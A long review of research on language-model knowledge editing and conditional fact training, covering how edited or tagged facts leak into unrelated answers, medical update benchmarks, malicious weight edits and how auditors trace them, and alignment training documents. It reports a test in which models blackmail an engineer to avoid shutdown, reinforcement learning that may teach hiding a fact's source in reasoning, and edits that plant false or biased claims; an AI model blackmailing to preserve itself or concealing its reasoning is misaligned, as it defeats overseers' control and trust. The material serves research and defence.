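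### Teaching a model to heed a tag

A model can learn to treat some training texts as less reliable if the rest of its training gives it a reason to. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) showed this with meaningless tags. The study replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The training data contained definitions, each made of a tag, a string and a name, along with separate questions and answers about the strings.

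The two tags were also random. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the second never did. After training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on this mixture, the researchers trained it on new definitions, some with each tag, and no questions. It then answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions carried the first tag. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was stronger in larger models.

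The tags had no meaning before training, so the model could only have learned to discount one of them by seeing that the definitions with that tag were unreliable. A warning in plain English has an obvious meaning, but in the experiments with disclaimers, nothing else in the training data rewarded the model for acting on it. Whether the training data rewards acting on a warning may matter more than the warning's wording. The model trained on the tags still did not ignore the unreliable definitions completely. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on questions about strings with a wrong definition than on questions about strings with no definition, even though its training data contained correct answers to other questions about the wrongly defined strings.

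Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, wanted one model that would treat any fact inside a particular tag in its prompt as something it already knew, but would be unaffected when the tag was absent. Such a model would let researchers test how it behaves under many different false beliefs without training a new copy for each.

Each training example starts with a false fact inside the tag, followed by a document that assumes the fact is true. The model learns to predict only the document. The main version used Qwen3-8B and 1,025 facts, with up to about 500 documents per fact. Sutradhar and Roger then put unseen facts in the tag and asked questions that depended on them. They counted an answer as belief only if it agreed with the fact and neither the answer nor the chain of thought cited the tag as the source.

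The belief rate on simple questions about new facts was 0.09 for the original model. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. One new fact said that Microsoft was founded in Seattle in 1978. When a user pointed to business records from 1975 in Albuquerque, a Llama model trained in this way replied that Albuquerque had been an early office and not the founding site. (The records are right.)

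### Does the belief stay off without the tag?

Models keep the warning only if they are trained with some care. When Sutradhar and Roger trained on the tagged documents alone, the false beliefs leaked into answers without the tag at a rate of 0.56 even with the lowest learning rate, and 0.77 with the highest. Putting the tag before every document that contained the false facts was not enough to confine them.

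To prevent this, they added about 29,000 chat examples to nearly 500,000 documents. Many paired the original model's answer with an ordinary request that had no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact. These examples show the model what to do when the condition doesn't hold, which a bare warning doesn't do.

The learning rate also affected whether belief rose without the tag. All three rates tested produced the same level of belief when the fact was in the tag. Without the tag, belief stayed at the original model's level at the lowest rate but rose at the two higher ones. Testing only with the tag in place would have missed this difference.

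Another test suggests that the effect still spreads a little. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activations into words, and counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong". When the system prompt contained a false statement without the tag, the original model averaged 1.74 such words, while the trained models averaged 0.31 to 0.34. This reduction was intended only for statements inside the tag, where the trained models' count was almost zero. The test measured only activations, and it is unclear how much the change affects the models' answers.

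The tagged model was better at telling real names from invented ones than models trained on documents about one fact. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original Qwen3-8B scored 0.94, the tagged model 0.84, and the 25 single-fact models 0.62 on average.

### Tagged facts under challenge

When challenged, models were more likely to stop asserting facts in the tag than facts from ordinary document training. In one test, a user asked about a false fact, questioned the answer and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. Across 80 facts, the tagged model still asserted the fact after both objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. In a similar test, models trained on documents about a single fact kept asserting it more often than the tagged model did.

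Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the fact without mentioning the tag. After this training, the share of conversations in which the model stuck to the fact rose to 55%. But the reward also covered the chain of thought. As Sutradhar and Roger note, the model may therefore have learned to hide where a fact came from without believing it more firmly. This makes the belief rates measured after this stage weaker evidence of what the model believes.

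Results were also less clear for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 tagged facts, it followed them about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the tag. The researchers wanted the model to treat the facts as its own knowledge, so by their standard this was mostly a failure. The result is more encouraging for someone who wants a fact to stay within its stated conditions, because the model usually identified where a fact came from when it used it.

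## Why does it matter for safety and reliability?

Some facts hold only under certain conditions, and a model that applies them elsewhere may give harmful advice. Each cancer trial, for instance, compares treatments for a particular disease, at a particular stage, by a particular measure of success. The drug combination FULV is inferior to another, IFL, as a follow-up to the main treatment for colon cancer, judged by how long patients live without the disease returning. This result doesn't show which combination is better for colon cancer that has spread, or for another cancer. A model that had learned only "FULV is inferior to IFL" would give the same answer in all these cases.

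### Updating models with cancer trials

*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models take in new medical knowledge, using 6,196 such comparisons from HemOnc.org, a curated database of cancer treatments. The researchers updated models with 283 results from 2025 onwards that were probably not in the models' training data, in 48 weekly batches ordered by publication date. They tested 12 methods on five models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, two of which specialise in medicine.

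The basic question is whether one treatment is superior to another, inferior or no different. The researchers also reworded the question, reversed the order of the treatments (so that "inferior" becomes "superior"), and asked about a nearby fact, usually a comparison for a different condition in the same group of cancers. The table shows the change in score after updating, in percentage points, averaged over the five models.

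| Family | Method | Update | Reworded | Reversed | Nearby fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct weight edits | AlphaEdit | −10 | −17 | −18 | −38 |
| Direct weight edits | MEMIT | +21 | +12 | −5 | −27 |
| Memory or prompt | GRACE | +46 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Memory or prompt | IKE | +51 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Memory or prompt | WISE | +14 | +7 | −1 | 0 |
| Memory or prompt | MEMOIR | +60 | +51 | +14 | +2 |
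| Fine-tuning | LoRA-Merge | +51 | +39 | +20 | −6 |
| Fine-tuning | O-LoRA | +63 | +50 | +25 | −6 |
| Fine-tuning | SEEKR | +64 | +51 | +27 | −4 |
| Retrieval | Keyword search | +11 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | Search by meaning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(These averages come from the paper's results for each model. Its main text gives lower averages for fine-tuning as a family: 49, 36 and 19 points for the first three columns. The twelfth method, in which the model plans its own searches, did about as well as the other retrieval methods.)

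Direct weight edits harmed nearby facts most. One of them, AlphaEdit, also lowered scores on the updates it was meant to teach. The fine-tuning methods, which train small sets of added weights, did mild harm on average, nearly all of it to one model. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B lost 21 to 31 points on nearby facts, while no score on the other four models moved by more than 1.4 points.

GRACE gained 46 points on the update but only half a point on rewordings. Hospital staff who checked a GRACE update with the original question would think it had worked, but a doctor who phrased the question differently would probably get the old answer.

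The reversed questions come closest to testing for leaks. If an update teaches the answer "inferior", that answer becomes wrong when the treatments swap places, but a model that ignores the order will still give it. Adding the average gains to the starting scores of 35% and 40% gives about 99% on the update questions but only 67% on the reversed ones for models updated with SEEKR, and about 95% and 54% for MEMOIR. A model that answered every update question correctly but ignored the order would still be right on reversed questions when the answer was "no difference", as it is for 43% of the full benchmark. MEMOIR's 54% is not far above that. This suggests that many of its errors were leaks, but Thede and colleagues don't report which wrong answers the models gave.

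Their test of nearby facts doesn't separate leaks from model damage either. Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for agreement with the correct comparison, so an answer carried over from an update could score as badly as an incoherent one. Damage probably explains much of the harm from direct weight edits. In separate tests of general abilities, basic competence fell by an average of 79% after AlphaEdit updates and 36% after MEMIT updates, compared with 3% to 5% for the fine-tuning methods. Counting how often a wrong answer matched the one just taught would help identify leaks, although with only two possible wrong answers, half of random errors would also match.

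The harm also depends on the data. When Thede and colleagues repeated part of the study on two models using general facts from Wikidata, MEMIT lowered scores on neighbouring facts by only 1.9 points.

A doctor might ask the model to recommend a treatment without naming the two options. No method of updating the models noticeably improved these recommendations. Fine-tuning changed the scores by less than a point on average, even though the models had learned the comparisons almost perfectly. Direct weight edits lowered the scores by about 20 points. The models also lost earlier updates as new ones arrived. SEEKR raised scores by 51 points on the latest updates but 30 on earlier ones, and MEMOIR raised them by 47 and 17. A medical model can therefore apply a new result too broadly in one answer and fail to use it in another.

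### Errors that are hard to notice

A leaked answer can be as fluent as a correct one, so the user has no sign that anything is wrong. *Position*, a paper on the risks of model editing (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), cites studies in which people tended to trust the well-structured, academic style of language models. It adds that a user who spots an error will probably blame a weak model rather than suspect an edit. The cited studies concern model-written text in general, so they are only indirect evidence about leaks.

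Some forms of leak must be easier to notice than others. If a model answers "Steve Jobs" when asked what year Microsoft was founded, the mistake is obvious. But if it names the current president when asked about 2023, or applies a trial result to the wrong stage of a disease, the answer is of the right type, and a reader would need to know the correct answer already to see the mistake.

Developers can miss leaks if they check a correction only on the question it was meant to fix. MEMIT's edits to Llama-3.1-8B passed almost every paraphrase question but leaked on most questions about other attributes of the subject, so a reviewer who tested only paraphrases would approve nearly all the edits.

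A test of general ability may not reveal the problem either. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted false or harmful statements in models to study how they affect later reasoning. ROME and MEMIT edits succeeded 72% to 99% of the time on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models largely kept their general abilities, but their locality scores were only 37% to 50%. The researchers conclude that such edits are hard to detect. That may be true for someone who runs only standard ability tests, but the low locality scores suggest that questions related to an edit would often reveal it.

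Editing can also weaken a model's safety training. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) tested edited models on questions that invite toxic or untruthful answers, and found that a few dozen edits could make them less safe. This is probably closer to general damage to the model than to an edited fact leaking into answers where it doesn't belong, because the models became less safe as the number of edits grew.

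### Malicious edits

Someone could also edit a public model on purpose to spread false information or bias. Youssef and colleagues argue that the risk is serious because editing takes little compute and anyone can share a modified model online. Platforms that host such models don't check whether a new version contains only the changes its publisher describes.

Overgeneralisation makes the consequences of an edit harder to predict, even for the person making it. In experiments that Youssef and colleagues review, inserting one biased statement increased bias in other categories, and inserting one unethical answer led to more unethical answers on other topics. A malicious edit may therefore cause harm well beyond the inserted statement.

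The same side effects make an edit easier to discover. With ROME and MEMIT, the edited fact mostly turns up in answers to other questions about the same subject. An auditor who suspected tampering with facts about a company could ask about its founding date, headquarters and products, and look for the same wrong answer appearing repeatedly. Youssef and colleagues call editing stealthy, citing high scores on tests of unrelated facts, but those tests mostly cover other subjects, where these errors are less common.

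That approach works only if someone already suspects that a fact has been edited. Classifiers that use a model's internal states can also tell edited facts from unedited ones, but they too need a list of facts to check, and they do less well on edits made by learned editors. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to recover the edited answer from the weights alone. They placed an edited matrix in a model, gave the model a fixed, meaningless input, and trained other weights until the model produced the edited answer. They trained on 600 edits and then tested the method on new ones.

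They also tried to undo the edits. ROME's change has rank one, and the edited matrix W′ is itself a sum of rank-one pieces,

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …,

in order of decreasing size σ. If the edit is unusually large, most of it should be in the first few pieces, so deleting those pieces should remove it. The table shows the results for ROME, in per cent.

| Model | Edited answer recovered | Recovered for unfamiliar relations | Original answer restored |
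|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 94.5 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.5 | 91.2 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 87.5 | 62.9 |

The last column is somewhat optimistic. It gives the best result for each model after deleting up to 15 pieces, and an auditor without the original model wouldn't know how many to delete. The main tests also used single edits and assumed that the auditor knew which matrix had changed.

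Youssef and colleagues attribute their success in recovering edited answers mainly to the abnormally high probability that editing gives those answers. This high probability may also contribute to leaks. If so, an editing method that raised this probability less would help honest developers avoid leaks, but it might also make malicious edits harder to trace.

### Teaching models how to behave

AI companies also use training documents to shape a model's values and behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and states that "its content directly shapes Claude's behavior". Anthropic wants the content to influence the model's behaviour widely, because nobody can write a training example for every situation. The danger is that a model learns to behave well only in situations like those in its training,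 or that it picks up something from the documents that the developer didn't intend.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training on documents can affect a model's behaviour in situations quite different from those the documents describe. They trained Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They tested the models on fictional dilemmas, including one in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

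The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a dilemma similar to those in the test and didn't misbehave, but this lowered misbehaviour in the test only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised *users* about their ethical dilemmas, worked as well as a large set of the transcripts with reasons. The model trained on those conversations also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour.

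Training on examples like the test dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it removes a warning sign without fixing much of the underlying problem. A developer who looked only at the dilemmas would make the same mistake as one who checked an edit only on the question it was meant to change.

After training on the documents, the model also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what it thinks itself. In the terms used for edited facts, it had learned something about the subject "Claude" without fully applying it to itself. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, still showed this gap.

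OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports much less spread. The researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs chose to behave well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which the AIs behaved badly, and a third on no such documents. They then gave all three reasoning training but no safety training.

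On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the first copy gave the best answers and the second the worst, as expected. These differences mostly disappeared in ordinary chat. In tests where the model acted as an agent, for example by writing code, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

In chat, both copies trained on documents about AIs behaved at least as well as the copy trained without them, even though one set showed AIs behaving badly. Stories about bad AIs might have been expected to teach bad behaviour, since models often lose the warnings attached to false claims, as in *Negation Neglect*. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment made the topic more prominent for the model, whether the AIs in them behaved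 well or badly. Slocum and colleagues saw a similar effect with implanted topics.

The two companies' results don't necessarily conflict. Kutasov and colleagues used documents that explained principles and included the characters' reasons, and the benefits lasted through further training on harmful requests. OpenAI used short fictional scenarios and followed them with training on mathematics and code, which did little to reinforce what the model had learned about behaviour. The models and most of the tests also differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

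The documents a model is trained on may also influence what it learns later. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the behaviour a developer wanted, then on examples of that behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen first. To predict how far the effects of new training will spread, a developer may therefore need to know what the model was trained on before, as well as what is in the new training data.

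Safety researchers also depend on planted facts when they test models. In one experiment, OpenAI wanted to know whether a model would follow the preferences of an automated grader over those of another authority. One copy of the model learned from invented documents that graders reward a certain way of writing loops in code, while EU law requires another. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers measured

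grader gap = (use of the first style when the grader prefers it) − (use of the first style when the law prefers it).

Reading about a coding style might make a model use it more often, regardless of who prefers it, which would bias a test with only one copy of the model. But both copies read about both styles, so this effect should largely cancel out in the difference between them. The gap grew during reinforcement learning.

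### How much harm do leaks do in practice?

Leaked edits probably cause little harm today. Many systems get new facts by searching documents when a question is asked, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In the cancer tests, this kind of retrieval did not damage general abilities and barely affected nearby facts. The editing methods that leak most also seem unlikely to reach many users, since *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* calls existing methods "impractical in the production environment".

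A system that retrieves studies instead of editing the model can still apply a result outside its conditions if it relies on the wrong study. Keyword search found the right study among its top three results for only 40% of the update questions, and for none of the requests for a recommendation, which didn't name the treatments. When the model planned its own searches, it often found a related study with the wrong disease stage, comparison or measure of success. When Thede and colleagues gave the models the correct evidence, scores for recommendations rose by 20 to 49 points, so better search would help a good deal.

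Another objection, specific to malicious edits, is that most people use proprietary models such as ChatGPT, which outsiders can't edit. Youssef and colleagues reply that journalists and organisations with privacy concerns often prefer models they can run themselves, and may pass on false output to many readers. They add that an employee with access to the weights could edit a proprietary model. Both are plausible ways for harm to occur, but they aren't evidence of how often it does.

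The size of the tested models is a more serious gap. The cancer results were similar across all five models, with medical specialisation making little difference, but none of the five had more than 8 billion parameters. The models whose leak rates were measured are also small. The alignment studies used models closer to real products, but they measured behaviour rather than leaks of particular facts.

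There appears to be no well-known case of an edited fact showing up in answers where it doesn't belong in a deployed product. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because someone outside the company would see a wrong answer without knowing what caused it.

The closest documented case involves a stylistic habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and its training happened to reward metaphors about such creatures. The reward applied only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions also increased without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion.

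Mentions of goblins were still concentrated in Nerdy replies, which made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions. Someone who only compared Nerdy replies with the rest might have concluded that the habit was mostly confined to the Nerdy setting, and missed its growth elsewhere.

The habit also passed into GPT-5.5, a later model that never had a Nerdy personality. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI describes a loop in which a model's own outputs become training data. A leaked fact could spread the same way if a developer trained a new model on an edited model's answers. OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had started training, so it added an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the goblins.

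## What reduces leaks, and at what cost?

Most remedies for leaks also make the new fact harder for the model to recall when a question calls for it. Some constrain how an edit is calculated, some change what a model learns from text, and others keep the fact outside the main network. One of the simplest is to change a single setting in MEMIT.

### Constraining the edit

An unedited model can often use a new fact sensibly when it reads the fact in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues use this behaviour as a template in a method called Learn the Inference. For the Microsoft edit, they give the unedited model the sentence "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs", followed by the editing prompt. They then search for a new value v* that minimises

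λ · D_subject + β · D_output + α · [−log P("Steve Jobs" | editing prompt)].

D_subject and D_output are Kullback–Leibler divergences between the unedited model given the extra sentence and the edited model without it. D_subject compares their internal states at the end of "Microsoft", in a layer above the edited one. D_output compares their predictions for the next word. The last term is the usual editing loss.

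When Zhang and colleagues removed D_output, the method did little better than plain ROME. Removing D_subject did less harm. D_output probably helps by stopping the search from making "Steve Jobs" much more probable than it would be for a model that has only read the fact.

Wang and colleagues instead limit attention drift. Their regulariser, Selective Attention Drift Restriction, adds this penalty to the search for v*:

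γ · Σ KL(original attention weights ‖ edited attention weights).

The sum covers only heads that focus too much on the subject. A head qualifies if, at the end of the prompt, it gives the subject's last token more weight than any head in that layer did before the edit. Restraining every head worked less well for both learning the edit and preventing leaks.

A third method, RETS, moves the edit from the subject to the relation (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Relation Also Knows*). ROME changes what the model retrieves at the end of "Microsoft", before the model has read the relation. RETS makes the change at the last word of the relation, such as "by" in "Microsoft was founded by", and in a later layer (the 18th of 28 in GPT-J). By then the model has read both the subject and the relation, so a question about the founding year can produce a different key from a question about the founder.

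However, a prompt about another subject, such as "Amazon was founded by", may now produce a key similar to the edited prompt's. RETS therefore collects keys K_r from such prompts and penalises changes to their values. In ROME's formula, this replaces C with C + K_rK_rᵀ. On GPT-J, the score for neighbouring subjects was 65.5% with this penalty and 23.7% without it.

The table shows how often each model favoured the edited answer where that answer was wrong, and how often it favoured the new answer over the old one on paraphrases. Each cell gives the percentage for the ordinary edit, then for the edit with the remedy.

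| Remedy | Edit | Same subject, other attribute | Other subject, same relation | Paraphrases (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the Inference | ROME, GPT-J | 93.2 → 71.6 | 20.4 → 18.1 | 99.3 → 96.3 |
| Learn the Inference | MEMIT, Llama-2-7B | 76.6 → 52.4 | 21.9 → 19.7 | 96.8 → 91.7 |
| Attention regulariser | ROME, GPT-J | 88.1 → 72.3 | 19.7 → 19.1 | 99.6 → 96.4 |
| Attention regulariser | MEMIT, Llama3-8B | 82.6 → 64.6 | 17.5 → 17.0 | 99.5 → 98.9 |
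| RETS instead of ROME | GPT-J | 51.5 → 16.7 | 20.6 → 34.5 | 99.0 → 74.2 |
| RETS instead of ROME | Llama-2-7B | 46.4 → 16.9 | 22.6 → 27.7 | 93.4 → 74.6 |

The three papers used different questions, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

RETS removes most of the leaks to other attributes, but it misses about a quarter of paraphrases and leaks more often to other subjects. This pattern of leaks fits the key-based explanation, because an edit tied to a relation should spread to other subjects through that relation. Liu and colleagues call RETS the most balanced method, but on GPT-J its average over their four main scores is 80.7, slightly below ROME's 81.7. GPT-J's text also became more repetitive, with a fluency score of 542.4 under RETS compared with 620.5 under ROME. The constraint on other subjects seems to be responsible, since the score without it was 618.1.

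The other two methods reduce performance on paraphrases much less, but they still leave the edited answer more likely than the correct one on at least half of the questions about other attributes. They also don't fully restore the probability of the correct answers. For GPT-J edited with ROME, Learn the Inference lowered the average probability of the edited answer on those questions from 54% to 10%, but raised that of the correct answer only from 1.8% to 3.5%, about half its level before the edit.

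Counting only which answer is more probable can also hide a drop in the new answer's probability. For ROME on GPT-J, the attention regulariser lowered that probability on paraphrases from an average of 77% to 54%. This may not matter much, since the unedited GPT-J averaged only 6% to 14% for correct answers in the same tests. The extra computation is modest, at 9.65 seconds per edit instead of 7.80.

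Wang and colleagues also asked people to compare texts of up to 100 tokens from models edited with and without the regulariser. For ROME, the judges preferred the model edited with the regulariser on specificity in 28% of comparisons and the one edited without it in 18%, and saw no difference in the rest. The prompts were about the edited fact itself, so leaks to other attributes had little chance to appear.

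Another of their experiments tested whether an edit needs attention drift to work. They made 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL while preventing the search for v* from optimising the attention weights. About half of the edits still gave the new answer a probability above 95%. For these facts, the score on questions with the edited statement in front rose from 16% to 40%, while success on paraphrases fell from 100% to 91%. For the other facts, success on the editing prompt fell from 98% to 71%. Much of the drift therefore seems avoidable for some facts, but others are hard to write without it.

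None of these three methods teaches a model when the old answer still holds. PRISM Edit does this for dates, and CoRE protects edits from misleading text placed before a question.

### A slower search

ROME and MEMIT usually search for the new value with a learning rate of 0.5, which makes each step large. If the resulting vector exceeds a set limit, the program shrinks it to that limit. Later methods, including AlphaEdit, use the same settings because the search is fast and the edits work. Ye and colleagues found that even after this shrinking, the vectors at the subject's name were much larger than the model's normal ones.

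With MEMIT's learning rate lowered to 0.01 and the step limit raised from 25 to 100 so that the slower search could finish, the vectors returned to a normal size. On Llama-3.1-8B, this version did better than MEMIT with Learn the Inference on every measure compared: success on the edited prompts and the overfit rates on EVOKE's four tasks.

The result is striking because the change doesn't require a new theory of how models recall facts. But it comes from one model, and the comparison left out paraphrases. A gentler edit could leak less partly because the model learned the fact less thoroughly, and success on the exact editing prompt doesn't rule that out.

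Wang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this one. They varied ROME's learning rate on GPT-J between 0.05 and 0.4, and found that this balanced success and leaks less well than their attention regulariser did. For other attributes of the subject, leaks also correlated less with the size of the edited state (0.31) than with attention drift (0.62).

These findings are compatible with Ye and colleagues' explanation. The lowest rate Wang and colleagues tried was five times as high as 0.01, and they used it with a different editing method. They also calculated their correlation from edits made at the usual rate. If nearly all of those edits produced oversized vectors, differences in size among them would be weak evidence of what happens at normal sizes. A better comparison would run both remedies on the same edits and include paraphrases.

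### Four common remedies for overfitting

Zhang and colleagues also tried four general ways to reduce overfitting.

- **Limit the weight changes.** Constrained fine-tuning caps how far any single weight can move. A looser cap improved success on paraphrases but increased leaks, which were already severe by the time the paraphrase score was satisfactory.
- **Make many edits at once.** Larger batches made little difference with MEMIT. Each fact still had only a few examples of its own.
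- **Train on more sentences.** Adding rewordings of the edited fact improved paraphrases but made every leak score worse. Adding other facts about the same subject, such as "Microsoft is headquartered in Redmond", reduced leaks on all four tasks.
- **Spread the edit over more layers.** This reduced leaks with MEMIT and slightly lowered success on paraphrases.

The paper's abstract calls common remedies ineffective, which understates the effect of the two that helped. However, adding facts about the subject has an advantage on this test, because the added sentences closely resemble the questions about other attributes. The improvement on the other three tasks is better evidence that the method does more than prepare the model for the test.

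An edit may leave a model's other answers undetermined, which would explain the difference between the two kinds of extra sentence. Ten rewordings all give the answer "Steve Jobs", so a model could fit them by giving that answer whenever Microsoft comes up. A sentence about Redmond rules that out. The drawback is that a person or another model has to write and check the extra facts.

### Changing what the model learns from text

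The simplest precaution is to negate a false claim in the same sentence that states it, because models tend to lose a separate warning. Sun and colleagues developed two remedies for surprising words that spread to other answers.

The "stepping-stone" method rewrites the text before training:

1. Calculate the keyword's probability in its original place.
2. If it is very low, write a longer version that leads up to the keyword through intermediate descriptions.
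3. Train on the longer version, in which the keyword is less surprising.

For example, a text might first call the colour of joy a kind of red, then say that the red has an orange tint, and only then call it vermilion. Suppose "vermilion" originally had a probability of one in 100,000. The rewrite might give "red" a probability of one in 100, the orange tint one in 50 and "vermilion" one in 20. The product is still one in 100,000, but no single word carries all the surprise. (These numbers are invented, and a real rewrite need not preserve the product.)

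Sun and colleagues tested this on the four texts that caused the most priming for each of their 12 keywords. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma-2B and Llama-7B, and the models still memorised the original text. In PaLM 2, the method worked better than simple rewording or adding the text's logical consequences. Because these texts were the worst cases, the method would probably help less with typical texts.

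The second method, "ignore-k", leaves the text alone and changes the weight update:

1. Calculate the changes that training would make to the weights.
2. Rank them by size.
3. Set the largest 8% to zero and apply the rest.

Removing the largest changes from an update reverses the usual way of pruning, which keeps them. Sun and colleagues found this method by accident. Keeping only the largest 15% of changes preserved both the memorised text and the priming. When they kept the next 15% instead, priming fell, so they tried removing only the largest changes. Removing the top 4% had a mild effect. In PaLM 2, removing the top 8% lowered the median priming score by 96%, while memorisation was largely intact and predictions of Wikipedia text got no worse. The pattern was the same in Gemma and Llama.

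A 96% reduction would lower a priming score of 410 to about 16, so the keyword would still be about 16 times as likely as before training. No one knows why the largest changes contribute so much to priming and so little to memorisation.

The bigger uncertainty is whether a model can still use what it has learned, because the memorisation score tests only whether it predicts the keyword after the original text. A model could score well and still fail every paraphrase, as GRACE nearly does. An update with its largest changes missing might have the same problem.

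### How GRACE decides whether an edit applies

GRACE, the external-memory method by Hartvigsen and colleagues, makes the trade-off between leaks and missed paraphrases explicit. It finds the stored key kᵢ nearest to the question's activation h, and applies that edit only if the distance is within the edit's radius εᵢ:

‖h − kᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ.

GRACE can change the radii as edits accumulate. If a new edit lies close to a stored one and has the same answer, GRACE can widen the stored radius to cover both. If the answers differ, it shrinks the radii so that the two regions don't overlap. But it adjusts the radii only in response to other edits, so a question about Microsoft's founding year doesn't change them.

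The distances in the next table are invented.

| Question | Distance from key | Radius 1 | Radius 3 | Radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the founder of Microsoft? | 0 | Edited | Edited | Edited |
| When was Microsoft founded? | 2 | Original | Edited (leak) | Edited (leak) |
| Who established Microsoft? | 4 | Original (missed) | Original (missed) | Edited |
| Who is the founder of Amazon? | 6 | Original | Original | Original |

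A radius of 1 prevents the leak but excludes the paraphrase, and increasing it to 5 includes the paraphrase but causes the leak. No radius gets all four questions right, because the question about the date is closer to the key than the paraphrase is. Improving on this requires activations, or a measure of distance, that reflect whether two questions are about the same fact.

GRACE has low leak rates but fails on nearly all paraphrases, apparently because its radius is narrow. Most memory-based editors in the cancer-treatment tests showed the same pattern, though MEMOIR also handled paraphrases well.

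Storing an edit separately doesn't guarantee that it won't affect other facts. Wang and colleagues tested WISE, which routes some questions to a side memory, on GPT-J. The edited model preferred the new answer on 75% of questions about other attributes of the subject, compared with 20% before the edit, but on only 39% of paraphrases. Its text was also much less fluent, so damage to the model may explain some of the errors. Adding the attention regulariser reduced the rate to 64% for other attributes and 35% for paraphrases.

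### Editing a lookup table

Some recent models have a built-in memory that researchers can edit without changing the rest of the network. In DeepSeek's Engram design, the model looks up a learned vector for each short sequence of tokens, or n-gram, that ends at the current token. At the end of "the founder of Microsoft", it might look up vectors for "Microsoft", "of Microsoft" and "founder of Microsoft". DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use this kind of memory. Turning it off harms a model's recall of facts far more than its ability to use information in the prompt.

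Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, change only these vectors. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes several versions of the edited question, with different words before the subject.
2. The program searches for one change to the memory's output that makes the new answer likely in all of them.
3. It lists the n-grams that each version looks up at the end of the subject's name.
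4. It divides the change among their vectors, with a larger penalty for changing short or common n-grams, which many other texts use.

The last step minimises

‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖².

Each row of A records which n-grams appear in one version of the question. Row j of U is uⱼ, the change to n-gram j's vector. The rows of B are the changes wanted in the memory's output. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short and common n-grams.

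Suppose one version uses only "Microsoft", with a penalty of 1, and "of Microsoft", with a penalty of 0.1. Solving the formula gives "of Microsoft" 83% of the wanted change and "Microsoft" 8%. A sentence that mentions Microsoft after a different word therefore receives only 8% of that change.

On CounterFact, the new answer scored higher than the old one on 99.5% of edited prompts and 97.0% of paraphrases. The score for neighbouring subjects was 85.2%, close to the unedited model's 86.8%. Fine-tuning the same memory at the subject's name matched the score for neighbouring subjects but reached only 59.1% on paraphrases. Cai and colleagues also report nearly three times the accuracy of the best competing method on multi-hop questions when the model reasons step by step.

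These results look better than GRACE's, but CounterFact's neighbour questions don't cover other attributes of the edited subject. Edits could still leak to those attributes because an n-gram contains only the current token and the ones before it. At "Microsoft", the model looks up the same vectors for "Microsoft was founded by" and "Microsoft was founded in the year". In the invented example, "What is the headquarters of Microsoft?" would receive 92% of the change. Covering more wordings before the subject should help with paraphrases, but more questions about other attributes will then use edited n-grams. The later layers might still select the right answer, as they often do in unedited models.

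The method also requires a model with this kind of memory, so it can't repair the many models that lack one.

### Putting the fact in the prompt

A prompt edit cannot leak into a conversation that doesn't contain it, because the weights stay the same. But while the fact is in the prompt, it can affect other answers. Researchers can measure this effect by putting EVOKE's prefix questions to an unedited model.

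In Ye and colleagues' tests, putting the new fact before questions about other subjects raised the overfit rate by 20 points for unedited Llama-3.1-8B and by 22 for unedited Qwen3.5-9B. A ROME edit, without the new fact in the prompt, raised it by 5 points for each model. The tests used sentence completions, and a chat model that reads a clearly labelled update may do better.

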